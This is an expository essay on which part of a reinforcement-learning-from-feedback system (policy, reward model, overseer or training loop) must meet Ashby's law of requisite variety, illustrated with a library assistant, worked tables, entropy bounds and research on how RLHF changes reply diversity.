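# Which part of reinforcement learning from feedback needs requisite variety

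## Ashby's law and the parts of a feedback-training system

Reinforcement learning from feedback is a method of training an AI model on judgements of its behaviour. Developers use it where nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour but people can tell better behaviour from worse, and it is a standard stage in training assistants built on large language models. Requisite variety is an older idea from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. It is the number of different responses a controller needs to keep results steady while circumstances change. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) stated the idea exactly, as the law of requisite variety, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. A system that learns from feedback has several parts that one could describe as its controller, and it is not obvious which of them the law applies to, or what that part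 needs a variety of.

Developers might train an assistant to answer enquiries for a public library as follows. A borrower asks how to renew a book that somebody else has reserved, and the assistant writes two replies. One explains that the library does not renew reserved books and gives the return date. The other gives the ordinary renewal instructions, which will not work. A person compares the two and prefers the first. After collecting many thousands of such comparisons, the developers train a second model to give the preferred reply in each pair the higher score. This second model can then score replies that no person has read. The training algorithm has the assistant write new replies, scores them with the second model, and adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely.

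Nathan Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people compare replies instead of writing ideal ones because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. The preferred reply only has to be better than the alternative, so a comparison can still be useful when both replies are wrong. Lambert adds that comparisons work best when the replies come from the current family of models, since different models write in different patterns. This is one reason developers go through several rounds of collecting comparisons and training.

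The library assistant is the *policy*, the model being trained, which maps each situation or prompt to an action or a reply. The *reward model* is the second model, which learns from human judgements to score the policy's output. The *overseer* is the person or group whose judgements train the reward model or, in some systems, score the policy's behaviour directly. The *training loop* is the whole process of sampling behaviour, judging it and updating the policy, and it includes the developers' starting model and the data they use.

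Ashby's law could arguably apply to any of the four parts. The policy responds to the readers' enquiries. The reward model has to score whatever the policy does, which can lead people to believe that it must be as complex as the environment in which the policy acts. The usual correction, that it need only separate the outcomes that matter, is better but has its own limits. The overseer supplies the judgements on which the other parts depend, and the loop as a whole turns a poor assistant into a good one. Ashby wrote decades before such systems existed, so where his requirement applies has to be inferred from his definitions. The answer therefore depends heavily on those definitions and on conditions that popular versions of the law tend to omit.

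### The game and the bound

The *variety* of a set is the number of distinguishable elements in it, or the base-2 logarithm of that number, measured in bits. A pack of 52 cards has a variety of 52, or 5.7 bits. The count depends on the observer, and no single count is the true one. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* gives the example of a semaphore with two arms that can each take eight positions. The arms can form 64 combinations, but an observer too far away to tell one arm from the other can distinguish only 36. This dependence on the observer matters a good deal in feedback training, where a tired person comparing two long replies may miss differences between them.

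Ashby derived the law from a game between two players, D and R. D stands for the disturbance, which is whatever varies and would push outcomes away from the desired ones if unchecked. R stands for the regulator, whose responses keep the outcomes acceptable. Both players can see a table. D picks a row, then R sees that choice and picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R wins if it is *a*.

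| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

With this table, R can win every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R could also force *b* on every round, or *c*, so anyone who could give R orders would have complete control of the outcome. R needs all three moves to win reliably, because each column contains only one *a*. With only α and β, R would lose whenever D picked 3.

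To get a general result, Ashby excluded tables that make R's task too easy and considered only those in which no outcome appears twice in the same column. In such a table R always has to react, because staying in one column produces a different outcome for every row. Suppose the table has r rows and c columns. R's strategy assigns one column to each row, so it marks r cells, one per row. Suppose also that R tries to keep the number of different outcomes in those cells as low as possible. To get the first row's outcome again in the second row, R must change column, and to get it in the third, R must change to yet another column. After c rows R has used every column, so the next row brings a new outcome, however the outcomes are arranged in the table. One outcome can therefore fill at most c of the r marked cells, so at least r/c different outcomes remain.

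The book's own illustration has nine rows and three columns, so R cannot get below nine divided by three, or three outcomes. A particular table may keep R well above this bound. In this one, one outcome appears in each of the first three rows, in a different column each time, which is the most rows the argument allows one outcome to cover. But the table also has five rows of which no two share an outcome, so the fewest outcomes R can reach is five.

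Logarithms turn the quotient into a difference. Write V(D) for the variety of the disturbances in bits, V(R) for that of the responses and V(E) for that of the outcomes. Then

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R).

Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a regulator with one fixed response leaves all the variety of the disturbances in the outcomes. With two responses it can at best halve the number of outcomes, and with three it can at best reduce it to a third. Ashby summarized this as "only variety can destroy variety". In one of his examples, a press photographer has to photograph twenty subjects that differ in distance and light. The camera needs at least twenty settings if all the negatives are to be equally sharp and dense.

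Most tables outside textbooks do contain repeats. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* has a five-row table with plenty of them, and three of its four columns are enough to show the effect:

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | d | a |
| 2 | a | d | a |
| 3 | d | a | a |
| 4 | d | b | a |
| 5 | d | a | b |

Here R could play γ without even looking and would get *a* in four rows out of five. If an outcome can appear up to k times in one column, then c columns can hold it up to kc times, and the argument above leaves at least r/kc outcomes where it used to leave r/c. In logarithms,

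V(E) ≥ V(D) − log k − V(R).

The log k term measures how much the environment reduces disturbances without the regulator acting. Ashby's example is a tortoise's shell, which turns many different blows and bites into much the same negligible disturbance of the tissues inside, so no regulation is needed. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, Heylighen and Joslyn call this effect buffering. They point out that a much-cited stronger form of the law does not hold in general because it leaves out buffering. That form requires a controller to have at least as much variety as the perturbations it faces. Their counterexample is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poison in a fairly complex environment. The belief that a reward model must match its environment in complexity has the same form as this stronger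 version, so it needs a further argument that buffering is absent.

### The same law in terms of information

Counting rows treats a disturbance that arrives once a year like one that arrives every minute. Ashby proved the law a second time for disturbances that keep coming, using entropy, the measure of average uncertainty that Claude Shannon introduced in his theory of communication. H(D) is the uncertainty about the disturbance, in bits, and H(R) and H(E) are the uncertainties about the response and the outcome. H(R|D) is the uncertainty that remains about the response once one knows the disturbance. The ban on repeats within a column now becomes the condition that, with the response known, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance:

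H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R).

The total uncertainty about D and R together is the same whichever of them one learns first, and therefore

H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R).

Putting H(E|R) in place of H(D|R) can only make the right-hand side larger, or leave it alone. That side is then H(R) + H(E|R), the joint uncertainty about response and outcome, which can never exceed H(R) + H(E). Rearranging gives

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

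The middle term raises the bound when responses are erratic. It is zero when R is a determinate function of D, meaning that the same disturbance always brings the same response. For a fixed H(R), the bound then takes its lowest value, H(D) − H(R). If the environment provides buffering, this lowers the bound by a further constant K, which corresponds to log k.

The three-by-three table shows the effect of the penalty. Suppose D picks the three rows equally often, so that H(D) is about 1.58 bits. If R follows the winning rule, H(R) is also 1.58 bits, H(R|D) is zero, and the outcome is always *a*. If R always plays α, the outcome is as uncertain as the disturbance, at 1.58 bits. If R instead chooses a column at random, with equal probability, H(R) is again 1.58 bits, but so is H(R|D). The two terms cancel, and the outcome is as uncertain as when R always plays α. Variety in the responses therefore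 helps only if the responses depend on the disturbance. The difference H(R) − H(R|D), now called the mutual information between disturbance and response, limits how much R can reduce the uncertainty of the outcome. A library assistant that could write a million different replies, but chose among them without regard to the enquiry, would be no better a regulator than one with a single reply.

Ashby therefore restated the law as a limit on communication, in which a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel. He matched it with Shannon's Theorem 10, which, in Ashby's wording, limits the amount of noise a correction channel can remove from a message to the amount of information the channel can carry. Shannon's noise corresponds to the disturbance, and his correction channel corresponds to the regulator. In regulation, the message has zero entropy because the regulator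 has to transmit something constant.

An exercise in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* shows that the limit applies both to the information a regulator receives and to the actions it takes. A general faces ten enemy divisions, each manoeuvring with a variety of a million bits a day, or ten million in total. He gets his intelligence from ten signallers, who can each transmit 60 letters a minute for eight hours at two bits a letter. Together they can send him only 576,000 bits a day, so he cannot achieve complete regulation, however clever he is. Even if he knew everything about the enemy, he would still be limited by his orders, which he can dictate at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day. Ashby elsewhere compares a driver who cannot see through a wet windscreen with a ship whose rudder has stuck. Either defect lowers the regulator's capacity, and each has to be fixed separately.

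### From steady outcomes to acceptable ones

In these versions success means few outcomes, or predictable ones. The library wants good ones. Ashby wrote η for the acceptable set, the outcomes that count as good enough, and he described a successful regulator as one that keeps every outcome inside η. The counting argument adapts to this aim in a single step. Suppose there are N disturbances, and any one response leads to an acceptable outcome for at most k of them. Then m different responses can take care of at most mk disturbances. Taking care of all N requires that mk be at least N, and so the regulator needs at least N/k responses. In bits, V(R) ≥ V(D) − log k. (The letter k has changed its meaning slightly. In the buffering term it counted repeats of one outcome within a column; here it counts all the acceptable cells in a column, whichever outcomes they hold.)

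If no outcome appears twice in a column, a column can contain at most as many acceptable cells as there are acceptable outcomes, and the result is the original law rearranged. In the three-by-three table with *a* as the target, N is 3 and k is 1, so R needs all three moves. In the five-row table, the column with the most *a*'s is γ, which has four. Five divided by four rounds up to two, so R needs at least two responses. Two are enough, because R can use γ against the first four rows and β against the fifth. If the target is *b*, however, R has no successful response to the third row, which contains no *b*. Adding more responses of the kinds already in the table would not help.

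Now let both *a* and *b* be acceptable in the same table. Column γ contains only these two outcomes, so R can play γ every time without failing. R now needs only one response, although the variety of the outcomes has risen from one to two. If the aim were to have as few outcomes as possible, this would be worse regulation, even though every outcome is acceptable. Low variety doesn't guarantee acceptable outcomes either. Ashby observed that a good thermostat must hold the temperature within a narrow range and that the range must be the desired one. A water bath that always stays at 60 °C has no variety in its outcomes, but it is useless to an experimenter who needs 37 °C.

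The version with a target suits feedback training better, and it makes the variety required depend heavily on what counts as acceptable. Suppose the library's readers send sixty kinds of enquiry and any one reply is right for at most four of them. The assistant then needs at least fifteen different replies. If the library accepts "please ask at the desk" as an answer to anything, k rises from four to sixty and one reply is enough. Ashby calls this lowering of standards "somewhat trivial", but warns against forgetting it. It may be less trivial in a trained system than he thought, because a reward model that gives high scores to evasive replies enlarges the acceptable set without anyone deciding to.

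How the outcome is described matters, as does the standard. A searchlight that follows an aircraft swings through a wide range of angles relative to the ground but keeps its angle to the aircraft at zero. Ashby used this example to answer the objection that living things are not constant, and the same reply applies to assistants. A good library assistant sends out texts that differ enormously. Whether each text answers the enquiry is a variable with two values, yes and no, and good regulation keeps it at yes.

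### What the law takes for granted

Ashby's law applies only once somebody has fixed the acceptable set, η. Ashby was explicit that one has to know what is important before discussing regulation. A cat must keep itself dry and a fish must keep itself wet, and one could not have discovered either fact from a theory of regulation. Likewise, one cannot use the law to find out what an assistant's goals should be or whether a reward model has captured them. A regulator may satisfy the law perfectly even if η is bad.

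The law is also a mathematical statement about how letters can be arranged in a rectangular table. Ashby remarked that it does not depend on experiment, and that no new device or circuit could overthrow it. Neither could a new training algorithm. All the empirical risk is therefore in the numbers one puts in. Whether there are really sixty kinds of enquiry, and whether one reply serves at most four of them, are matters of fact about readers and replies. A component that falls short of the bound must fail somewhere, but one that meets it may still fail, either because the right response to some disturbance does not exist, as with *b* in the five-row table, or because the regulator has enough responses and uses the wrong ones.

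People tend to overestimate the variety of the disturbances by multiplying the possible values of every feature, as if the features varied independently. When features depend on each other, fewer combinations occur than the multiplication gives, and Ashby called any such reduction a constraint. British traffic lights have three lamps, which would allow eight combinations, but they show only four. If the library described its enquiries by ten yes-or-no features, it could list 1,024 combinations, but the relevant N would still be sixty if only sixty kinds ever arrived. Ashby thought that finding constraints among the disturbances was the most interesting way for a small regulator to cope with a very large system. If the regulator's capacity and the standards are both fixed, this is the only way to make an impossible task possible. He held that learning also depends on constraint, since an animal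 can learn a maze only if the maze keeps its pattern from one day to the next.

Repetition is the constraint Ashby worked out in most detail. A water bath may meet one of three disturbances in any minute: a cold draught, a patch of sunshine, or a cold object put into it. Over 400 such events, there are 3 to the power of 400 possible sequences, and full regulation needs a sequence of responses with at least as much variety. A simple machine with three responses, one for each disturbance, produces the right sequence every time because it applies the same short rule 400 times. An argument that a component must be enormously complex because it might face an enormous number of histories therefore has to show first that no such rule covers them. The short rule is enough only while the constraint holds, and the machine may have no suitable response to a fourth kind of disturbance.

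Requisite variety is easy to confuse with the good regulator theorem, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). The law limits what a regulator can achieve with a given number of responses, while the theorem concerns the form of the best response rule. Conant and Ashby took the theorem to show that a regulator must model the system it regulates. In their setup, the system and the regulator jointly determine an outcome, and success means the lowest possible entropy of outcomes. They noted that staying inside a set of good outcomes is a separate criterion. If a regulator's responses to one state sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another, shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall would lower the entropy, so the regulator is not optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to any one state therefore all lead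 to the same outcome, and all but one of them can be discarded. The simplest optimal regulator is thus a mapping from states of the system to responses, which Conant and Ashby called a model. Commentators have disputed that word, with good reason. A rule that gives the same response in every state is also a mapping, and it is optimal if that response keeps the outcome constant, even though it carries no information about the system. The proof establishes that the best regulators need not randomise, but not that a policy or a reward model must contain a representation of its environment in the ordinary sense, and it does not specify how complex either must be.

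Neither result specifies which object is R. Ashby defined the disturbance, the regulator and the table purely by function, and he warned that a first attempt to draw the boundaries between them in a real system may need correction. In the library example, D is most obviously the readers' enquiries and R the assistant. Ashby also treated the making of a regulator as a process that must itself remove variety, since many different machines might have resulted. On that reading, the finished assistant is an outcome, and something else has to be the regulator.

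## Which component is the regulator in use, in training and under supervision

To apply Ashby's law to a real system, we need to know which outcomes someone wants to keep acceptable, what variation threatens them, and which part can respond in time. For the library assistant, the answers differ between use, training and supervision. When borrowers use the assistant, their questions vary and the assistant stays as the developers left it. During training, the assistant varies, and the developers care about which assistant they end up with. If a librarian checks every reply before it goes out, the replies vary and the librarian responds to them.

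| | In use | In training | Under live supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance (D) | the situations or prompts that arrive | the many policies that could come out of the process | the actions or replies that the AI proposes |
| Regulator (R) | the policy | the process of judging behaviour and updating the policy | the overseer |
| Outcome (E) | the result for the person who asked | the finished policy | what happens once the overseer has allowed, changed or stopped the action |
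| Acceptable set (η) | results in which the reply answers the enquiry | policies that behave well enough | results in which useful actions go ahead and harmful ones do not |

The policy is therefore the regulator in use, the outcome in training and the source of disturbances under live supervision. Ashby described no such systems, so the table is an inference from his definitions, though they largely determine the roles once the process is chosen. The regulator is whatever keeps E inside η by taking a value that depends on D. When an assistant answers borrowers unsupervised, only the policy does this. The reward model is usually no longer running by then, and the people who compared replies are no longer involved.

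Each process also has a part that the regulator cannot change, which Ashby called the table, T. In use, T consists of the facts about which reply solves which borrower's problem. In training, T includes how the algorithm changes the policy for a given score. Under live supervision, T consists of the effects the librarian's interventions can have, for example whether holding back a reply leaves the borrower no worse off.

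### The person who sets the target

The library's managers decide what the assistant is for, so *An Introduction to Cybernetics* would class them as the controller, C, rather than the regulator, R. C sets the target, and R must obey. In the three-by-three game, R can force any of the three outcomes, so C can even order the sequence *a*, *b*, *a*, *c*, *c*, *a*, and R will produce it whatever rows D picks.

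C needs enough variety to tell the targets apart, which is 1.58 bits for three targets, regardless of how much D does. Suppose C names *a* once and keeps it as the target for 1,000 rounds. D can produce 3 to the power of 1,000 different sequences, a variety of about 1,585 bits, and R must respond to every move, but C still contributes only 1.58 bits. C would contribute more if there were more targets to choose from, or if it kept changing the target, since each change is a new message. A manager can therefore be in full control of an assistant that handles far more kinds of enquiry than the manager could list. But this control depends entirely on R, because if R has too few moves, C can name *a* clearly and still not get it every time.

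*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and distinguishes the entity that sets the goals from the system it uses to achieve them. The two can overlap to any degree. The paper counts an entity as in control if it can set and reset its goals, and if its system has a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, requisite variety, and subsystems whose goals are sufficiently aligned with its own. Requisite variety is thus a condition on the system, as Ashby made it a condition on R. Chin and colleagues take it to include how much physical power the system has, how often it can intervene, and whether its decision-making will use that power.

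Their condition about resetting goals qualifies the small figure for C. If the library changes its lending rules, the managers need a way to get the new target to an assistant that has already left training. Without such a channel, C cannot send even 1.58 bits. Developers can provide one, for instance by having the assistant read the current rules with each enquiry.

Naming a target also takes little information in the game because both players have the table in front of them, so R knows at once what *a* requires. Developers turn to feedback training when they have no such table to give the model. They can instruct it to give good replies, but to the extent that it does not know which replies are good, the judgements have to supply that information. Supplying it is part of making the regulator, for which Ashby had a separate measure.

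### Making a policy as an act of regulation

Ashby used "designing" for any way of being responsible for a machine's final form. His examples in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* include the genes that determine the formation of a heart and a mathematician who programs a computer. In each case many machines could have resulted and one did, so he treated designing as communication from the maker to the thing made. To measure this communication, he suggested imagining that the designer must do everything by telephone. The quantity of design is then the number of bits the line has to carry, and a line with less capacity is insufficient for the design.

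The measure is the same however the selection is made. A customer may pick one of three radios, an engineer may choose one of three circuits, or the owner of a radio with all three circuits built in may turn a switch to one of three positions. Ashby treated each of these as the same selection, one from three. The owner only needs to know how the switch affects the radio's output, not how the radio works inside, and Ashby called this design in a black box. Developers who train a neural network are in much the same position. They cannot tell from the policy's internal numbers how it will behave, but they can judge what it does and reinforce the changes that improve it.

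The number of bits depends on which alternatives were open at the start. In one exercise, Ashby asks how much design goes into a penny stamp. The answer is about 50,000 bits if the stamp is treated as 15,000 dots, each at one of ten intensities, but 1.58 bits if it is treated as the Queen's choice from three submissions. The larger figure includes the work of narrowing the possible stamps down to three, which somebody else did before the Queen saw them. The amount of design in a trained policy is likewise defined only relative to the policies it might have been instead. Developers who start with a model that already writes fluent English have far less left to exclude than those who start with random weights.

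It also matters to count distinct behaviours rather than settings. In another of Ashby's exercises, three resistors in parallel can each be 10, 20 or 30 ohms, which gives 27 ways to choose them, or 4.8 bits. But swapping two resistors doesn't change the total current, and only ten distinct electrical results are possible, so a designer who cares only about the result has to supply 3.3 bits. A large network has an enormous number of possible settings, many of which behave alike. Training has to remove only the variety of distinguishable policies, which can be far smaller than the variety of settings.

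Ashby held that only another regulator, or natural selection, can produce a regulator, because a maker who reaches the goal from whatever components and designs are available is acting as a regulator. Natural selection prevents an infinite regress because it favours organisms that regulate well and needs no maker. The chain of makers behind a feedback-trained policy is short, because people set up the process of judging and updating that produced it.

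The training process includes the human comparisons, the reward model and the algorithm that updates the policy. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, the policy improves step by step without moving far from the version that wrote the replies, so each update selects only among nearby policies. None of these parts could remove the variety alone, because comparisons change nothing until an update uses them, and without scores the algorithm has no direction in which to move the policy. In training, R is therefore the whole process, and we can measure each part's contribution by adding up the selection it supplies.

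A maker can have less capacity than the regulator it makes. Ashby imagined somebody who has to correct the temperature of a water bath 100 times a day for a year, which takes 36,500 one-bit decisions to raise or lower the temperature. If the same person can make a thermostat with, say, 1,000 bits of selection, those 1,000 bits bring about the other 36,500, an amplification of about 36 times. This is possible because the disturbances repeat. The people who train a policy therefore do not necessarily need as much variety as the policy needs over a year of use.

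### The case for each component

People who say that the policy needs requisite variety are thinking of a deployed system. Situations vary, the outcome depends on both the situation and what the policy does, and no other part reacts to each situation. The number of different things the policy can do therefore limits how many situations can end well. These premises are true of an assistant that works without supervision. In *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence*, Cody, Shadab and colleagues (2022) also treat an AI system as the regulator of its environment. They conclude that a system can fully determine the outcomes only if its outputs have at least as much variety as the environment's other inputs. They have the roles right for a system in use, but their formula has no term for buffering, so it overstates the variety needed whenever one reply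 suits several situations.

The reward model ordinarily isn't running when the borrower writes. Its scores act on the policy during training, where they help to select one policy from many, so a wrong score does damage only as far as it changes which policy is selected. Some argue that the reward model must match the variety of the environment because it must score whatever the policy does, the policy's behaviour is as varied as the environment, and every wrong score lets a bad reply through. The first premise is true, but the argument treats the score as a response to an enquiry that decides what the borrower gets.

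Developers can also keep the reward model running after training, for instance to choose the best of eight candidate replies to each enquiry. The reward model is then part of the regulator in use, which makes the argument stronger. But the choice among eight replies has a variety of three bits, however many kinds of enquiry there are. Choosing well may take a great deal of knowledge, which Ashby's count of responses does not measure.

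The overseer is the regulator if the AI's actions are what threatens the outcomes, if the overseer sees each action in time to intervene, and if different actions call for different interventions. All three conditions can hold under live supervision. But when people compare replies for a training set, no borrower receives those replies, so there is no outcome to protect. These people are then a source of selection in training, and they also act as C if they decide what counts as a good reply. Even under live supervision, the third condition can fail. If stopping a harmful action always leaves things acceptable, "allow" and "stop" are enough responses for any number of different harms, and the overseer's only difficulty is knowing which to use.

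Once the overseer is R, the AI becomes D in Ashby's game, so arguments about advanced AI can use the law in two opposite ways. With the AI as R, the argument is that a system which has to maintain itself in a complex environment must be fairly complex. With the AI as D, the environment is full of advanced AI systems, and the law's requirement applies to the channel through which people correct the effects on whatever they want to protect. Chin and colleagues treat the AI as D when they argue that people can lose control through disruption by AI even if no AI gains control. Both uses can be legitimate at the same time, since a person may set an assistant's policy while the assistant's replies influence what that person wants. But each use needs its own evidence, because showing that an AI can cope with a wide range of situations does not show that its overseers can cope with the AI.

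The argument for the whole loop is about training and treats the finished policy as the outcome. Training could produce many policies, few of them acceptable, and only the selection supplied by the process narrows them down. The process as a whole must therefore supply at least as much selection as the required reduction. This is the safest of the four conclusions because it does not depend on any one component, but for the same reason it is little help to a developer deciding whether to hire more judges or enlarge the reward model. It also does not guarantee that the policy will be adequate in use. If no policy within reach has enough different replies, even perfect selection will leave some enquiries without a right answer.

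### Whether the choice of boundaries is arbitrary

The same assistant can be regulator, outcome or disturbance, which may seem suspicious, because if we are free to redraw the boundaries, perhaps we can make any component the regulator. Ashby did allow redrawing, and in one case recommended it. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* he considers a table T that is "noisy", meaning that the same disturbance and response do not always lead to the same outcome, because some further influence also affects it. His remedy is to count that influence as part of D. He adds that nobody can allow for the noise "magically by merely thinking differently about it". Once D includes the influence, a new rule for R may restore regulation, but it will have to be more complex than the old one because it must account for more.

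Suppose the library has two branches with different lending rules, which the developers forgot. The same reply to the same enquiry is then right for one borrower and wrong for another. Counting the branch as part of the disturbance turns the sixty kinds of enquiry into 120. If each reply is right for four kinds at each branch, or eight of the 120, the assistant still needs at least fifteen different replies. But it now has to find out which branch the borrower uses, and its rule has twice as many entries. Redrawing the boundary has revealed what the developers missed, but the assistant is still the part that has to reply.

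Ashby thought that in very large systems, one could often draw the line between D and T equally well in several places. The animals in a herd of cattle, for example, affect each other much less than the parts of one animal do, so one could treat a neighbouring animal as part of the system or as a source of disturbance. He expected that this choice would not significantly change the final conclusions, but insisted that one has to draw some boundary to say anything definite.

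These adjustments don't change the outcome or the target. But moving from use to training changes the outcome that somebody wants to keep acceptable from the borrower's result to the finished policy. Two people who agree about E and η, and about which parts can respond in time, should also agree about R, even if one assigns an influence to D that the other assigns to T. If they still disagree about which component needs requisite variety, they are probably talking about different outcomes.

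### One help desk, three quantities

A company's help desk receives 64 equally likely kinds of request and has 16 stock replies. Each kind of request has one right reply, and each reply is right for exactly four kinds. The requests have six bits of variety, and because each reply handles four kinds, there are two bits of buffering. The desk therefore needs 6 − 2 = 4 bits of variety in its replies, which means it needs all 16. If it lost one, it would give wrong answers to four kinds of request, or a sixteenth of all requests. Without the buffering term, we would conclude that the desk needs 64 different replies.

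Suppose a judge reads a request together with the desk's reply and marks the reply right or wrong. Of the 1,024 possible pairs of request and reply, 64 are right and 960 are wrong. The verdict has two levels, or one bit, because an outcome is either in the acceptable set or outside it. Naming the kind of request as well would add no information about whether the outcome is acceptable. But the one bit measures only the verdict. To judge all 1,024 pairs correctly, the judge must know the right reply to every kind of request, either from memory or by working it out each time.

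Suppose next that the desk has its sixteen replies but nobody has told it which reply goes with which request. The 64 kinds can stand in 64! different orders. If the first four in the order get the first reply, the next four the second, and so on, then the order within each group of four makes no difference, and the number of possible assignments is

64! / (4!)^16,

or about 10 to the power of 67. The base-2 logarithm of this is about 223 bits. An error-free yes/no verdict can at best halve the number of assignments that are still possible, so if verdicts are the only source of information, it takes at least 223 of them to be sure of finding the correct assignment. This already makes use of the knowledge that each reply is right for exactly four kinds. A trainer who did not know that would face 16 to the power of 64 possibilities, or 256 bits, so the constraint is worth about 33 bits.

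To get near this minimum, each question has to divide the remaining possibilities roughly in half. Ashby illustrated how much difference this makes with a search for one particular atom among the about 10^73 in the visible universe. Checking them one by one, at a million atoms a second, would take more than 10^57 centuries. Asking which half of the universe contains the atom, then which half of that half, and so on, would take just over four minutes at one question a second.

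When a judge sees one reply to one request, the verdict at the start supplies about a third of a bit on average, less than the full bit that halving the possibilities would give, because any particular reply has only one chance in sixteen of being right. Suppose the trainer takes each kind of request in turn and tries the replies one by one. Finding the right reply takes one verdict if it is first on the list, two if it is second, and so on up to fifteen. The sixteenth also takes fifteen, because it must be right if all the others have failed. The average is 135/16, or about 8.4 verdicts for each kind of request, which comes to 540 for all 64. The trainer could save some of these by crossing off each reply once it has been right four times. The trainer would save more by showing the judge eight replies at once and asking whether the right one is among them, then four, then two, then one.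 That takes four verdicts for each kind of request, or 256 altogether. How much a two-level verdict conveys therefore depends on what the trainer shows the judge.

All three figures are in bits, but they measure different things. The policy needs four bits for each request, a single verdict can carry at most one bit, and the trainer needs 223 bits, once, to pick out the correct rule for all 64 kinds of request together. One figure can also change without the others. If there were 128 kinds of request and each of the sixteen replies were right for eight of them, picking out the correct rule would take about 471 bits, but the policy would still need four bits for each request and the verdict would still have two levels.

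Once trained, the original desk makes four bits' worth of correct choices with every request. After 56 requests the total is 224 bits, more than the 223 bits that went into choosing its rule. Like Ashby's thermostat, the desk can continue as long as the same kinds of request keep coming.

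## The policy: enough distinct responses for the situations it meets

When the policy is in use, it is the regulator, and the number of responses it needs depends on which situations can share a response. If we list every acceptable response for each situation, the policy's requisite variety is the size of the smallest set that contains at least one response from every list.

The number of distinct responses a policy needs can be larger than the bound from Ashby's counting argument, which divides the number of situations by the largest number that one response can serve. Suppose a library's assistant receives six kinds of enquiry. A reply that sets out the opening hours and lending rules answers four of them. The other two, about a lost card and a damaged book, each need their own reply. Six divided by four rounds up to two, but the assistant needs three replies. Checking enquiries in pairs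 can also give too low a number. Three enquiries need two replies if every pair shares an acceptable reply but no reply suits all three.

The number of situations affects how many replies the policy needs only through these lists. Borrowers can ask about the opening hours in a million different wordings, and one reply answers them all, although recognising them as the same question may take a large model.

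### Variety across prompts and within one prompt

A language model's replies vary because prompts differ and because the model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same prompt differently. Regulation in use needs only the variety across prompts. Variety among replies to the same prompt corresponds to H(R|D) in the entropy version of Ashby's law and is zero for the best regulator.

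Training needs varied replies to the same prompt, because feedback can only reinforce replies that the policy produces. Suppose the library receives four equally common kinds of enquiry, and the assistant has four replies, each right for a different kind. At first it gives the right reply half the time and each of the three wrong ones a sixth of the time. After training it gives the right reply every time.

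| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the right reply | 50% | 100% |
| Variety of replies over all enquiries | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Variety of replies to one kind of enquiry | 1.79 bits | 0 bits |
| Variety that depends on the enquiry | 0.21 bits | 2 bits |

The assistant still uses all four replies equally often, so it has kept its variety across prompts. It now always gives the same reply to a given prompt, and this loss of variety within prompts has made it a perfect regulator.

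Suppose the library changes a rule, so that one kind of enquiry now needs a reply that used to be wrong for it. The untrained assistant gives this reply a sixth of the time, so eight sampled replies would include it about 77% of the time, and a judge could reward it. The trained assistant never gives it in answer to this enquiry, though it gives it every day in answer to another. A judge can still mark the old reply wrong, which makes others more likely, but this doesn't show which of the other three is right. In real models the probability of a reply rarely falls to exactly zero, but at one in a thousand, eight samples would include it less than 1% of the time.

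Some uses do need different replies to the same prompt. A novelist may want twenty plot ideas, and a programmer who can test each attempt benefits from varied attempts. Researchers may want a model to imitate a varied population of survey respondents, so the loss of diversity reported in the Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* matters directly to them. These cases fit Ashby's definitions if the disturbance includes the attempt number or the identity of the imitated respondent.

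### What a policy can do and what it will do

Chin and colleagues distinguish a system's intrinsic variety, which is what it can do, from its effective variety, which is what it will do. In their example, a heating system that is powerful enough to heat a room but configured never to run at full power has less effective variety than intrinsic variety. They hold that Ashby's law refers to effective variety. This agrees with the entropy version of the law, which is calculated from the responses a regulator actually gives. The counting version limits what the regulator could achieve with the moves available to it, so intrinsic variety matters there too.

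If the library assistant can explain inter-library loans but always sends borrowers to the desk, a better decision rule will fix this. If it has no information about inter-library loans, no decision rule will produce the right reply, and somebody has to supply the information.

Intrinsic variety is hard to define for a language model, because random sampling gives almost every possible text some tiny probability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even picking words uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution to a mathematical problem. A usable definition therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts. A policy's output in a single attempt is a fair measure of its effective variety, and what it can produce in, say, 256 attempts is a rough measure of its intrinsic variety.

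### How feedback training changes the variety of replies

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured both kinds of variety after training on human feedback. They trained LLaMa, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. Two versions learned from example summaries, and one of them was then trained further by reinforcement learning with a reward model. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from each version. They measured diversity within a prompt by comparing the 16 summaries of one post, and diversity across prompts by comparing one summary from each post.

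They used three measures: how many different word sequences the summaries contain, how far apart they are in meaning, and how often they contradict each other. On the first two, reinforcement learning greatly reduced diversity among summaries for the same prompt, but only slightly across prompts. The versions did not differ meaningfully on the third. The reinforcement-trained version also wrote better summaries of both Reddit posts and news articles, though it had not trained on news articles. One would expect roughly this pattern from a policy that is becoming a better regulator.

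Kirk and colleagues also used the same reward model to choose the best of 16 summaries from the first version. This did not reduce diversity across prompts on the first two measures, so the reward model alone cannot explain the small loss there. When they increased the penalty for moving away from the first version, diversity within a prompt fell further, and so did performance, even though the penalty might be expected to preserve diversity.

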